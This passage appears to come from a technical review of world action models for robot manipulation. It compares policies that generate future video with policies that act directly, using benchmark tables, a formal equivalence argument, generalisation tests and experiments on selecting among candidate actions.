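| Open a microwave | 53.5 | 8.5 | 53.5 | 49 |
| Move a stapler onto a pad | 70.5 | 83 | 87 | 71 |
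| Hand a block from arm to arm | 88 | 92 | 95.5 | 52 |
| Hang up a mug | 60 | 63.5 | 64 | 34 |

On the stapler press and the can, both versions that generate video did far worse than both versions that don't. Chance would rarely produce that pattern twice, so the imagined future probably misled the robot on those tasks. Without those two tasks and the microwave, the generating versions lead Fast-WAM by about one point on the remaining 47. Removing the three worst tasks after seeing the results favors the generating versions, but the averages seem to be nearly tied because small gains on many tasks offset heavy losses on a few.

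On LIBERO, generating video may help slightly. The joint and video-first versions scored 0.9 and 0.4 points higher than Fast-WAM, and the lead was larger on the Long suite. One released Fast-WAM checkpoint can run either way, which rules out differences in training. It scored 98.55% when it generated the video first and 97.75% when it acted directly. If each figure covers 2,000 episodes, the gap is about 16 episodes, a little under two standard errors.

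Differences in test setup can change scores by more than this. Hugging Face's *FastWAM*, a documentation page for its robotics library, reports 96.4% over 2,000 LIBERO episodes for a released Fast-WAM checkpoint, 1.2 points below the original result. Both benchmarks test these policies in distribution, so the scores don't measure whether generating the future helps in unfamiliar conditions.

### What the video objective teaches

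The version without video training also starts from Wan2.2, which was already pretrained on video, so the 8 points measure only the value of continuing to predict video on robot recordings. Video pretraining may contribute more, but the experiment has no version without it.

The gain may come from predicting the next frames of robot recordings, which could teach the network how grippers, blocks and mugs move. Alternatively, the video objective may preserve what the generator had already learned, which training on actions alone can overwrite. To reduce that risk, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) freezes the generator's original weights early in action training. Yuan and colleagues' four versions can't separate these explanations, but a fifth version with a frozen video network would help.

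### Comparisons with other robot policies

Unlike most of the policies that Yuan and colleagues compare it with, Fast-WAM had no embodied pretraining, which is initial training on large collections of robot data. On RoboTwin it beat π0.5 (79.8%) and Motus (87.8%), another world action model, and came close to LingBot-VA (92.2%).

According to the official code repository, *FastWAM*, Fast-WAM was tested on instructions it had not seen in training, while LingBot-VA was tested on familiar ones, which should raise LingBot-VA's score by a point or two. The comparison therefore slightly understates Fast-WAM's relative performance.

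These outside comparisons are weak evidence about imagination, though, and the four matched versions are much better. Without embodied pretraining, LingBot-VA scored 80.6% on the tidy scenes, below the 82.8% of the Fast-WAM version with no video training. LingBot-VA learns to predict video and also generates it, so something else in its design or training must explain the gap.

### Folding towels with a real robot

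Yuan and colleagues also trained the policies to fold towels with a two-armed Galaxea robot, using 60 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations. They measured completion time as well as success because a robot that fumbles and retries may still finish.

The version without video training succeeded in 10% of attempts and took longer than any other policy. All three versions with video training did far better and clearly beat a π0.5 with no pretraining. The pretrained π0.5 was best on both measures, so video training gave only part of the benefit of a large body of robot data.

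Among the versions with video training, the one that generated video first had the highest success rate, but Fast-WAM finished faster. This result supports removing the video at run time less strongly than the RoboTwin result does, because the gain in speed came with a lower success rate. It also covers only one task on one robot.

Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card and the video-first version takes 810, which is the basis for the claim that Fast-WAM is more than four times faster. The joint version takes about 580 milliseconds, according to a reading of the paper's latency chart in a blog post, *[Paper Notes] Fast-WAM* (2026), so Fast-WAM is about three times faster than that version.

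The speed argument has weakened since March. *Video Prediction Policy 2* reduces the generator's denoising to one low-resolution step, which takes about 0.12 seconds, and its action module takes another 0.1. The total, about 0.22 seconds, is close to Fast-WAM's, although the hardware may differ. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that still imagines the future and takes 0.098 seconds per chunk on an RTX 4090. The model succeeded in 65 of 100 trials across five real tasks.

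Another option is to generate the frames in the background while the robot keeps moving. *GlanceWAM* (2026) does this, and argues that removing imagination at run time lowers success. If generation adds almost no delay, even the small gains on LIBERO could justify it, provided that developers can avoid losses like those on the stapler and the can.

### Two routes to the same policy

The near tie fits Yu's August 2026 proof that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a direct policy and a predict-then-act policy learn the same behaviour from the same demonstrations. Let h be the history the agent has received, a the demonstrator's next action, and y the future that followed in the recording. Let p(a|h) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a after history h.

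A direct policy π trains to minimise the average of −log π(a|h). This average splits into two parts:

E[−log π(a|h)] = H(A|H) + E[ KL( p(a|h) ‖ π(a|h) ) ]

The first part, H(A|H), is the demonstrator's unpredictability, which training cannot reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from the demonstrator. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the ideal direct policy is p(a|h).

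A predict-then-act model learns a forecast F(y|h) and an inverse model I(a|h,y) by minimising the average of −log F(y|h) − log I(a|h,y). The same split applies to each term, so the ideal forecast is p(y|h) and the ideal inverse model is p(a|h,y).

When the model acts, it samples from each part in turn, so by the earlier factorisation the overall probability of an action is

Σ_y p(y|h) p(a|h,y) = Σ_y p(a,y|h) = p(a|h)

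which is exactly what the direct policy learned. Two agents that choose each action with the same probabilities in the same environment also reach the same next situations with the same probabilities. Repeating this at every step shows that their whole episodes have the same distribution.

The earlier example of the robot and the box shows this with counts. Suppose the arm ends up to the left of the box in 60 of 100 demonstrations, and its first movement is to the left in 54 of those. In the other 40, it ends up on the right, and its first movement is to the left in 8. The direct policy learns that 62 of the 100 first movements went left, which matches the 0.62 from the factorisation.

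Yu also proves that, training aside, the two designs can produce the same behaviours. For any predict-then-act controller, there is a direct policy that gives each action the same probability. Conversely, a direct policy can be treated as a predict-then-act controller that always forecasts the same dummy future and ignores it.

### Where real systems depart from the proof

The equality requires the same demonstrations and history, perfect learning, futures sampled in proportion to their probability, and networks flexible enough to represent the right answer. The claim about whole episodes includes the demonstrator only if the demonstrator used no information that the robot lacks.

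Fast-WAM and its variants share their demonstrations and camera views, but their data is finite and their training imperfect. Yu shows how quickly small errors can add up. Let ε be the sum of the errors in the forecast, the inverse model and the direct policy, each measured as the largest gap in the probability of any event. Over T decisions, the two agents' episodes can differ with probability up to

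1 − (1 − ε)^T

If each part has an error of 0.01, ε is 0.03 and the bound over 20 decisions is 46%. Under the theory, trained systems can therefore differ widely, but only because of how well each one learned.

Prediction can help with that learning, since the future makes the demonstrator's action easier to infer. Yu measures the gain as the mutual information between action and future:

H(A|H) − H(A|H,Y) = I(A;Y|H) ≥ 0

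In the box example, the uncertainty about the first movement is about 0.96 bits without the future and 0.57 bits with it.

Fast-WAM can't benefit from this effect because its mask hides the future from the action module. Its 8-point gain must come from better features in the shared network, which Yu also lists among the practical advantages. A network of limited size may also represent a good policy more easily in two stages than in one. The proof doesn't exclude this because it assumes networks of unlimited size.

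### Predicting the result of an action nobody took

In Yu's narrow sense, a world model is meant to estimate P(Y | H, do(A = a)), the distribution of outcomes if something other than the recorded behaviour sets the action to a. An agent that ranks actions with such a model may do better than the demonstrator.

A forecast that ignores the candidate action can't play this role, because it has to average over the actions. Suppose that pushing a cup left always knocks it over, pushing it right never does, and the evaluation tries each push equally often. The best forecast that ignores the action is a 50% chance of a fall, which is wrong by one bit for both pushes. Yu proves that training can't remove this error when different actions lead to different outcomes.

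A predict-then-act model does contain more than its forecast. Combining its two parts with Bayes' rule gives the outcomes that tended to follow each action:

p(y|h,a) = p(y|h) p(a|h,y) / p(a|h)

In the box example, the arm ended up on the left in 54 of the 62 demonstrations that began with a leftward movement, or 87%. To use this rate to predict what would happen if the robot went left, we must assume that the demonstrator sometimes went left in that situation and that no hidden factor influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome.

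Hidden factors are plausible in remote-controlled demonstrations. For example, an operator might feel whether a drawer is locked, which the camera doesn't show, and pull only when it is unlocked. Every recorded pull would then open the drawer, so the recordings would look exactly like those of a drawer that is never locked. But if half the drawers are locked, a robot that always pulls will fail half the time. More recordings from the same operator wouldn't reveal the problem. Yu's proof has the same structure but uses abstract variables instead of a drawer.

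An agent that samples a future and then the action that goes with it reproduces the demonstrator, even if its model of consequences is exact. To do better, it has to use the model to rank actions. Yu therefore recommends testing whether a model's predictions are right for several specified actions from the same state, and whether comparing those predictions works better than the usual predict-then-act procedure. All four Fast-WAM versions imitate demonstrations and none compares candidate actions, so their near tie is evidence about whether imagining the future helps imitation, not whether it helps planning.

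## The same comparison on unfamiliar scenes and tasks

Fast-WAM nearly tied with policies that generate future video, but Yuan and colleagues ran their simulated tests under conditions like those in training. The near tie is therefore no evidence about how the policies compare on scenes and tasks missing from the robot data. Developers build policies on video generators largely because they hope these policies will do better in such cases.

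On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM's success in randomised scenes depended heavily on its training data. It succeeded in 91.8% of attempts when that data included 25,000 randomised demonstrations. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *CSWAM*) trained it on only the 2,500 tidy demonstrations, it succeeded in 63.7% of attempts in tidy scenes and 1.8% in randomised ones. Between August and November 2026, several groups asked whether the success rate would drop less for a policy that predicts the future at run time.

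### Three tests beyond the training conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, built two policies from Fast-WAM's design, with the same video generator, action module, data and training budget. The policies differ only in an attention mask, which sets whether the action tokens can use the future-frame tokens. One denoises the future frames alongside the actions in ten steps, like Fast-WAM-Joint, and the other drops the future frames at run time, like Fast-WAM.

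The first test changes the environment by using LIBERO-Plus, with no retraining. The second cuts the demonstrations from 40 or 50 per task to 10. The third covers new tasks by training on three LIBERO suites and testing on the fourth, with each suite held out in turn. The policy gets either no data from the held-out suite or video of its tasks without recorded actions, which trains only the video network.

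| Test | Future kept at run time (%) | Future dropped (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, as in training | 97.75 | 96.85 | 0.90 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 | 13.97 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 | 8.45 |
| Held-out suite, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 | 4.15 |
| Held-out suite, video only | 69.90 | 5.90 | 64.00 |

The first row reproduces Fast-WAM's near tie. The other gaps are far too large to be noise in the test episodes, except on a held-out suite with no data, where both policies score close to zero.

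In the last row, a policy learns from data that a direct policy can't copy. In the earlier factorisation, it learns p(v|o), what the new task should look like as it unfolds, from the video. It learns p(a|o,v), how to move the arm to reach a given future, from the other three suites. A policy that keeps the predicted future can combine the two. When the future is dropped, the video network has still learned about the new task, but the action module gets only features of the current frame and has never learned which actions go with them under the new instructions.

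A developer might still be able to teach a direct policy from the same video by inferring the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model and using them as labels, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that. Transfer also varied by suite. With video, the policy that keeps future prediction scored about 95% on the Spatial and Object suites but 57.6% on Goal and 31.8% on Long.

The same pattern holds on RoboTwin, at lower scores. With ten demonstrations per task, the policy that keeps future prediction scored 35.0% and the one that drops it scored 4.8%. On ten held-out tasks seen only in video, they scored 47.3% and 4.8%. LingBot-VA, which also generates video at run time, scored 3.9% and 1.1% on those two tests, so generating future video is not enough on its own for a high score.

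### Frames that are still pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then measured how clear the predicted future has to be. Without retraining the policy that keeps the future, they ran its video network for only the first few of the ten denoising steps. The action module used the features from the last of those steps for the rest of the action chunk.

In the first of the ten denoising passes, the future frames are still pure random noise. On the Spatial suite, running only this pass beat the policy with no future frames by 26.4 points under perturbation, 8.2 with ten demonstrations, 13.4 on held-out tasks without video and 89.8 on held-out tasks with video. The other nine passes, which account for nearly all the computation in generating video, added at most 1.8 points on any test and lowered the score under perturbation.

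Noise can be useful because of how flow matching trains the network. When the future frames are entirely noise, they contain no information about the actual future, so the network has to estimate what will probably happen from the current image and the instruction. The action module uses the network's internal activations from this step.

Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) prove in *iWAM* that, with the best possible estimate, one step from pure noise gives the average of all the plausible futures, whatever the noise was. Suppose one number in the compressed future frames ends up at 0.2 in half of the recordings that begin this way and at 0.6 in the other half. If the noise is 1.0, the correct direction (noise minus clean value) is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the best single guess is 0.6, and subtracting it from the noise gives 0.4. If the noise is −0.5, the best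 guess is −0.9, and the result is again 0.4. For a robot that could pass a box on either side, the average would be a blur of both routes.

The proof covers the network's output. The activations inside it could still represent the two routes separately, and the action module uses those activations.

"Imagining the future" is therefore a misleading description of what helps here, because the policy never generates a future frame or settles on a single course of events. It uses only the current image, the instruction and random numbers, so it gains no extra information and is formally a direct policy. Unlike Fast-WAM, though, it still runs the processing that the video network learned to do at the future positions.

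However, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise in the future positions with zeros or learned values, the score for held-out tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%, and the score under perturbation fell by more than 20 points. They suggest this happened because the video generator had only learned to predict from noisy frames.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how trained policies use the futures they generate by altering the two future time slots inside them. Mixing up to 50% noise into the slots changed the actions by less than 1% and barely affected success. Swapping the order of the slots changed the actions by 13% to 14% on LIBERO-Plus and cut success by 24 to 32 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies depend more on the order of events than on their exact appearance. Part of the loss may simply be because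 training did not include reversed futures.

### Simple-WAM

Zhou and colleagues turned the one-pass result into a policy called Simple-WAM. At run time, the video network makes a single pass over the current frame and future frames of pure noise. The action module then denoises the action chunk in ten steps, reusing the features from that pass at each step.

Simple-WAM makes one change to the usual training procedure, which draws a noise level at random for each example. It uses pure noise for half of the examples and keeps random levels for the rest, because the video network gets only pure noise at run time and would otherwise rarely train on it.

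| Change in LIBERO-Plus | Future dropped | Future generated | Simple-WAM | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 21.0 | 36.4 | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 49.5 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 73.6 |
| Image noise | 46.7 | 54.8 | 74.2 | 89.0 |
| Background | 52.0 | 54.7 | 72.9 | 94.1 |
| Object layout | 63.7 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| Instruction wording | 73.3 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 80.8 |
| Lighting | 77.5 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
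| Average | 53.8 | 67.7 | 79.5 | 84.4 |

Simple-WAM beat the policy that generates the future by almost 12 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an odd camera angle or background corrupts the generated frames, while Simple-WAM leaves those frames as noise, so there is nothing to corrupt. Its largest leads came with changed cameras, image noise, backgrounds and starting positions, which fits this explanation. Simple-WAM is also nearly as fast as the policy with no future, taking 74.7 milliseconds per chunk against 62.0, while the policy that generates the future takes 286.9.

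The last column is a reason for caution, because π0.5, a direct policy with no video prediction, had the best average. Unlike the other three, it was pretrained on large collections of robot data, so the comparison doesn't show that direct policies are better. It does show that a policy can be robust to changed scenes without predicting the future at run time. Pretraining helped much less on new tasks. π0.5 scored 9.4% on the held-out LIBERO suites, and it cannot learn from video without recorded actions.

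The results held on a real two-armed robot. Zhou and colleagues trained on 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as stacking bowls, and scored 30 attempts per task with partial credit.

| Real-robot test | Future dropped | Future generated | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions as in training | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 25.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| 50 demonstrations per task | 37.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
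| New task, video only | 10.0 | 68.9 | 87.8 |

### Two other groups find the gap

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar design, *Faster-WAM*, a month earlier. Their policy also runs the video network once, with pure noise in place of the future frames, and stores the resulting features. The action module reads these features at only 8 of its 30 layers, so each decision takes 253 milliseconds, compared with 321 for Fast-WAM on the same card.

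Zhao and colleagues also built a version with the same architecture and training but no future positions. It scored 51.0% on LIBERO-Plus, while the full version scored 73.6%, which is strong evidence that the future positions caused the gain. On a real robot picking strawberries, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 96.7% to 45.6% under new lighting, backgrounds and distracting objects. Under the same changes, Faster-WAM succeeded 71.1% of the time, and a policy that generated the future in full succeeded 55.6% of the time. With 90 attempts per policy, the latter's 10-point lead over Fast-WAM could be due to chance.

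LAWA still makes a forecast at run time, but one much smaller than video. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, first trained a network to compress the change between successive video frames into a few codes, called latent actions. Because the codes come from video alone, the network could learn from footage of people's hands as well as robots. The policy then denoises a sequence of latent actions together with the real actions and generates no frames.

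The policy uses this compact forecast: replacing it with noise at run time cut success on RoboCasa from 80.8% to 52.2%, and shuffling its order cut it to 56.4%. But much of LAWA's advantage depends on the extra human footage. With the footage, LAWA scored 1.5 to 2.0 points above the policy that generates video, but without it, LAWA scored 2.0 to 3.4 points below.

The three groups each trained their own versions of the two standard designs, so their LIBERO-Plus scores show how repeatable the gap is.

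| Group | Future dropped (%) | Future generated (%) | Group's own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 49.1 | 66.3 | Faster-WAM, 73.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 60.0 | 70.4 | LAWA, 74.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 53.8 | 67.7 | Simple-WAM, 79.5 |

Removing future prediction lowered the score by 10 to 17 points each time. But Fast-WAM's score varied by 11 points between groups, more than the spread between the three new methods, so the table can't show which of the three is best. LAWA's average also obscures its weakness on reworded instructions, where it scored 62.8%, well below Fast-WAM's 76.9% and the video-generating policy's 91.8%.

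### A larger gap on DROID

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues ran the comparison on much more varied data. They trained both designs on DROID and tested them in places that do not appear in it. Their video-generating policy generates the future first and then infers the actions, as Fast-WAM-IDM does. The simulated tasks were putting a cube in a bowl, a can in a mug and a banana in a bin. The real ones were putting three blocks in a bowl, taking a pen out of a cup and folding a towel.

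| Test | Future dropped (%) | Future generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, three simulated tasks | 9.2 | 96.7 |
| DROID, three real tasks | 13.3 | 80.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four kinds of change | 51.3 | 54.4 |

Each real task had 20 trials, and each simulated task had 20 at each of two replanning frequencies. These samples are small, but a difference of 8 versus 48 successes in 60 real trials is very unlikely to be chance. Many trials failed because the robot didn't follow the instruction. Fast-WAM put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of trials but never all three. In the pen task, it sometimes missed the pen and then handled unrelated objects instead of trying again.

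On LIBERO-PRO the gap is only 3 points. For that row, Kapoor and colleagues trained the video network first and froze it. When they trained the video and action parts together, the gap was 7 points. LIBERO-PRO modifies scenes that the policy trained on, whereas the DROID tests took place in entirely new surroundings. Many LIBERO-PRO scores are also near 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. Both policies succeeded about 10% of the time when objects started in new positions and at least 94% of the time when only the wording of the instruction changed.

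Two details suggest that Fast-WAM's lack of a predicted future accounts for only part of the DROID gap. First, the video-generating policy used prompt guidance, which compares the generator's predictions with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. Fast-WAM has no such setting, and many of its failures were failures to follow the instruction. Second, π0.5, which also predicts no future, averaged 65.0% on the simulated tasks, so Fast-WAM's 9.2% is a poor result for a direct policy.

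Tang and colleagues found a far smaller difference on held-out DROID recordings. They compared predicted actions with the operator's and did not run a robot. The policy with access to a generated future came within 0.1 of the recorded value (on a normalised scale) 53.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the policy without it. Small errors at each step can add up over a whole task, which may explain some of the contrast with Kapoor and colleagues' success rates.

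### Finding the noise behind a demonstration

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to match the video-generating policy's success without needing nine passes of the video network for every decision. Their method, iWAM, relies on a property of generators trained by flow matching. If the generator follows its learned path exactly, each sample of noise leads to one particular video, and the path can be followed backwards from the video to the noise.

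Ordinary generators need many small steps in either direction. iWAM's video network learns to jump between any two noise levels, t and s, in one evaluation:

z_s = z_t + (s − t) · v(z_t, t→s)

Here z_t is the video at noise level t, where 0 is clean frames and 1 is pure noise, and v is the average rate of change along the path between the two levels. Training requires that one long jump land in the same place as two jumps of half the length, and that a jump back undo the jump out.

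Training the action module then takes four steps for each demonstration:

1. Take the real future frames that followed in the recording.
2. Jump from clean to noise, which gives the noise that would have generated those frames. (On DROID, Kapoor and colleagues used two shorter jumps.)
3. Evaluate the video network once at that noise, as if to jump back, and keep its internal activations. The frames themselves are never generated.
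4. Train the action module to output the demonstrated actions from those activations.

Suppose a number in the compressed frames is 0.2 and changes at an average rate of 0.7 on the way to noise. The matching noise is then 0.9, and the jump back gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

On the robot, iWAM has no real future frames to start from, so it draws random noise, evaluates the network once and acts. It succeeded in 93.3% of trials in DROID simulation. On the real robot, a variant that denoises actions in only two steps succeeded in 85.0% of trials, three trials more than the video-generating policy. That variant was about six times faster than generating the video.

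The matching step matters most when a situation can develop in several ways. In the earlier example of the arm and the box, 60% of the demonstrations end with the arm on the left. Some noise samples lead to a future with the arm on the left, and the rest to one with the arm on the right. iWAM pairs every left-hand demonstration with a left-hand sample, so the action module learns that the two go together. If the noise were drawn independently, 40% of the left-hand demonstrations would come with a right-hand future, and the action module would learn to ignore the future as unreliable.

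### Why the two studies disagree about random noise

Kapoor and colleagues tested a version without the matching step, which trains the action module on a single pass from randomly drawn noise. On DROID it fitted the training data poorly and succeeded in less than 3% of simulated trials. Generating a complete future from the random noise did not fix the poor fit, which suggests that the mismatch caused it, rather than a lack of computation. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found a single pass over random noise sufficient.

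Differences between the datasets explain part of this. On LIBERO-PRO, Kapoor and colleagues' version without matching averaged 54.9% and iWAM averaged 54.0%, so the two papers agree on LIBERO. DROID has many operators and hundreds of scenes, and its demonstrations continue in more varied ways. When Kapoor and colleagues generated futures from random noise, the average squared pixel error against the recorded futures was more than ten times larger on DROID than on LIBERO, although they note that this also reflects visual differences between the datasets. Zhou and colleagues did not test on DROID or any dataset like it.

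The training procedures differ too. Simple-WAM uses random noise at run time, but in half of its training examples the future frames are the demonstration's real frames with noise mixed in. Its action module is therefore trained partly on futures that match the actions. The version that failed on DROID was never trained on such futures, and its frozen video network couldn't adapt to the action module.

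Two results fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues used pure noise in every training example, success on held-out Spatial tasks with video fell from 97.2% to 83.4%, although they attribute the drop to departing from how the video generator was pretrained. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an action module only on features from pure noise, which raised Fast-WAM's LIBERO-Plus score only from 53.6% to 58.5%. When they also trained the video network to predict a summary of the actual change that followed in each demonstration, the score rose to 76.7%. Using the summary without the noise positions gave only 54.8%, so the gain required both.

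On this reading, random noise is good enough at run time if training ties the network's forecast to the demonstrator's subsequent actions. Training Simple-WAM on DROID would test this directly. If Simple-WAM failed there, the variety of the data would be the more likely explanation, and developers would need something like iWAM's matching step.

### Familiar conditions and other routes to robustness

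The benefit of a generated future at run time seems to depend mostly on how far the test is from the training data. On RoboCasa, Li and colleagues' video-generating policy led Fast-WAM by 8.1 points when both were trained on a tenth of the demonstrations and by 2.5 points when both were trained on all of them. Tang and colleagues compared two matched pairs of policies on what appears to be the same 24 tasks, with the full data. Access to a generated future lowered success by 2.3 points in one pair and 4.0 in the other, but raised it by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus.

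They found a similar pattern for learning to predict during training. A policy trained only on actions did best on RoboCasa, while adding video prediction raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 78.0% to 81.2%. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, learning to predict video added 8 points in familiar conditions. The two designs differ in many ways, so the conflicting results may be due to the base model.

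Other changes can make a policy more robust. Liu and colleagues built CSWAM by keeping Fast-WAM's design, which does not predict the future at run time, and adding eight recent frames encoded by V-JEPA 2.1. This network learned to predict missing parts of videos as abstract features, which depend less on colour and texture than Fast-WAM's compressed images do. CSWAM scored 77.1% on LIBERO-Plus, close to Simple-WAM's 79.5%. On a real robot that sorted toys and folded towels in changed surroundings, it succeeded in 70.0% of 120 trials and Fast-WAM in 27.5%.

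Pretraining may explain some of that LIBERO-Plus score. Liu and colleagues write that they started from weights pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data, but their results table lists CSWAM as having no such pretraining. For RoboTwin, they report results with and without it. In randomised scenes, a policy trained only on tidy scenes reached 9.4% without the pretraining and 45.2% with it, while Fast-WAM rose from 1.8% to 10.2%.

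CSWAM and π0.5 recover much of the performance lost when lighting, cameras or backgrounds change, without using a predicted future. The case for keeping the prediction is stronger on tasks that the policy has seen only in video, because there it connects what the video network has learned to the actions. Liu and colleagues did not test CSWAM on such tasks.

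## Choosing among several imagined futures

Yu's analysis suggests that an agent can outperform its demonstrators by ranking actions by their predicted outcomes. In a common version of this, called best-of-K selection, the agent samples K candidate actions from its policy and executes the one whose predicted outcome scores best.

### Why a second sample can help

Suppose that 40% of the grasps a policy samples for a cup would succeed. A robot that imagines one future and makes the grasp that goes with it succeeds 40% of the time, as a direct policy would. Drawing a second sample and choosing between the two can raise that rate. Let p be the chance that a sampled grasp succeeds and r the chance that the score ranks a successful grasp above a failed one. Both samples succeed with probability p², and exactly one succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), so the success rate is

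p² + 2p(1 − p)r = p + p(1 − p)(2r − 1)

With p = 0.4, choosing between two samples with a perfect score (r = 1) gives a success rate of 64%, and a score with r = 0.7 gives about 50%. Choosing at random leaves the rate at 40%, and a score that is wrong more often than right lowers it. With K samples and a perfect score, the success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or 87% for four samples.

The improvement comes from the score, which adds information about which outcomes are good. A single sampled future adds none.

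It is also easier for a score to help here than for the checker described earlier, which had to be more accurate than the policy because it replaced a rejected draft with an action the policy favoured less. In best-of-K selection, every candidate comes from the policy, so a random choice does no harm and r only has to exceed one half.

The formula assumes that samples succeed or fail independently. In practice, the task may be so easy that every candidate succeeds, or the robot may already be in such a bad position that every candidate fails. Then p is 1 or 0, so p(1 − p) is zero and scoring the candidates cannot improve the choice.

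### How much a perfect choice would add

Cosmos Policy is a world action model that NVIDIA and Stanford researchers built from a two-billion-parameter video generator. As *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes, it generates a chunk of actions, an image of the scene after that chunk, and a value, which estimates how likely the robot is to complete the task from there. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how much selection could add to this policy on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. (They are a different group from the one behind Fast-WAM.)

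A simulator can return to an earlier moment, so they could try every candidate from the same starting point:

1. They ran the policy and saved the simulator's state at a decision.
2. They sampled 16 candidates from that state.
3. For each candidate, they restored the saved state, executed the candidate's first 16 actions, and let the policy finish the task with the same schedule of random seeds.
4. They recorded whether the task succeeded.

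They did this at 48 states, the first four decisions of 12 runs across four tasks. A random choice among the 16 candidates would succeed 68.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for an oracle, which already knows the outcomes. No real robot can use an oracle, but its success rate is the upper limit for any score that ranks the same candidates.

The 10-point gap comes from the 6 of 48 states where some of the 16 candidates succeeded and others failed. At the other states, either all the candidates succeeded (32 states) or all failed (10 states). If q is the share of successful candidates at a state, a perfect choice adds 1 − q to the success rate at that state. Over the 6 mixed states q averaged 17.7%, so the total gain is 6/48 × 0.823, or 10.3 points.

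Five of the six states came from the task of turning off a stove, and four of those came from a single run. Without that run, the gap shrinks to 4.0 points. But Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap in a second experiment. They took one decision from each of 64 episodes, at early, middle and late stages, and executed all 32 actions of each chunk. Thirteen states had mixed outcomes, and the oracle reached 59.4%, compared with 50.2% for a random choice.

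Both experiments change only one of the policy's decisions, so a good selector working at every decision might gain more. When Yuan and colleagues restarted whole episodes with different random seeds, the policy solved 64.3% of 720 scenes on its first run and 77.4% at least once in 16 runs. The extra runs raised the share of scenes solved from 20% to 63% for setting up a coffee mug, but left it at 63% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet.

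### What real scores recover

Yuan and colleagues then tested 17 scoring rules for choosing among four candidates at every decision, on 24 tasks with at least 50 attempts each. The rules included the policy's own value, measures of image quality and physical plausibility, and a VLM's judgement of the predicted image. This table gives a sample.

| Rule for choosing | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Single sample, no choice | 65.9 |
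| The policy's own value | 66.8 |
| Consistency of the background | 66.7 |
| Image sharpness | 66.1 |
| VLM rating of controllability | 65.6 |
| VLM rating of progress | 65.6 |
| Similarity to the current image | 65.5 |
| Physical plausibility (VideoPhy) | 64.3 |

Only three of the 17 rules beat the single sample, and the best gained 0.9 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.5 to +3.2. With that many rules, chance would produce a lead of about a point.

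Two of the rules used VLM ratings that often gave all four candidates the same score, one at 60.4% of decisions and the other at 79.1%. The robot then took the first candidate, as if it had sampled only once. Some ties may come from software errors, since the program could record a zero when it failed to read the VLM's answer.

The test also put scores designed for video at a disadvantage. Cosmos Policy predicts a single future moment, so the test applied those scores to repeated copies of one frame or to several nearly identical images. The results are therefore weak evidence about policies that generate real video.

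A cleaner test used the 48 saved states, where the outcome of every candidate was known. Choosing by the policy's own value led to a successful candidate at 32 states, as did using a VLM to compare the current image with the predicted one. Choosing by similarity to the current image succeeded at 33 states, and random choice would average 33.1. At the 6 states where some candidates succeeded and others failed, the first two methods had no successes and similarity had 1, while random choice would have about 1.

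Their values of r, the chance of ranking a success above a failure, were 0.54, 0.40 and 0.40. Six states are too few to tell whether any of these scores is better or worse than random guessing. On the second set of 64 states, the policy's own value reached 51.6%, far below the oracle's 59.4%, and breaking ties at random lowered it to 50.3%.

### Outcomes, predictions and scores

Selection can raise success only if the candidate actions lead to different outcomes, the predictions show the difference, and the score reflects it. Yuan and colleagues call these conditions task consequence diversity, outcome observability and ranking alignment.

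Outcomes differed at only 6 of the 48 states, which suggests that sampling more varied actions might help. The researchers tested this by picking the four candidates whose movements differed most from 32 at each state. The spread of the movements grew by about a third, but two quite different arm paths can still both miss the stove knob, and the oracle's success stayed at 72.9%, the same as for the first four candidates.

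It is less clear whether the predictions showed the differences that did exist. Predicted images for the same decision differed by an average pixel error of only 0.60%, though a small difference could still matter if it showed a finger just missing a handle. The researchers had not kept images of the actual outcome of each candidate, so they couldn't tell whether the predictions left out the differences or the scoring failed to detect them. In the main experiment, the predicted image also showed the scene after 32 actions, while the robot executed only 16 before planning again.

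In *Cosmos Policy*, a robot opening a ziploc bag lost its grip on the slider, but the model's forecast did not show the slip. The model's real-robot training data contained only successful demonstrations, so it had no examples of a failed grip.

A score can also select accurate predicted images without selecting actions that make progress. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues checked which predicted image was closest to a frame the camera recorded just after the decision. Choosing the prediction most similar to the current image achieved 60.5% of the possible reduction in pixel error. This rule works because little changes in so short a time, but it also favours candidates in which the robot accomplishes nothing.

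### A judge trained on failures

Selection did help Cosmos Policy after its developers retrained a copy of the model on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including the model's own failures. The original model still proposed the actions, and the retrained copy judged them.

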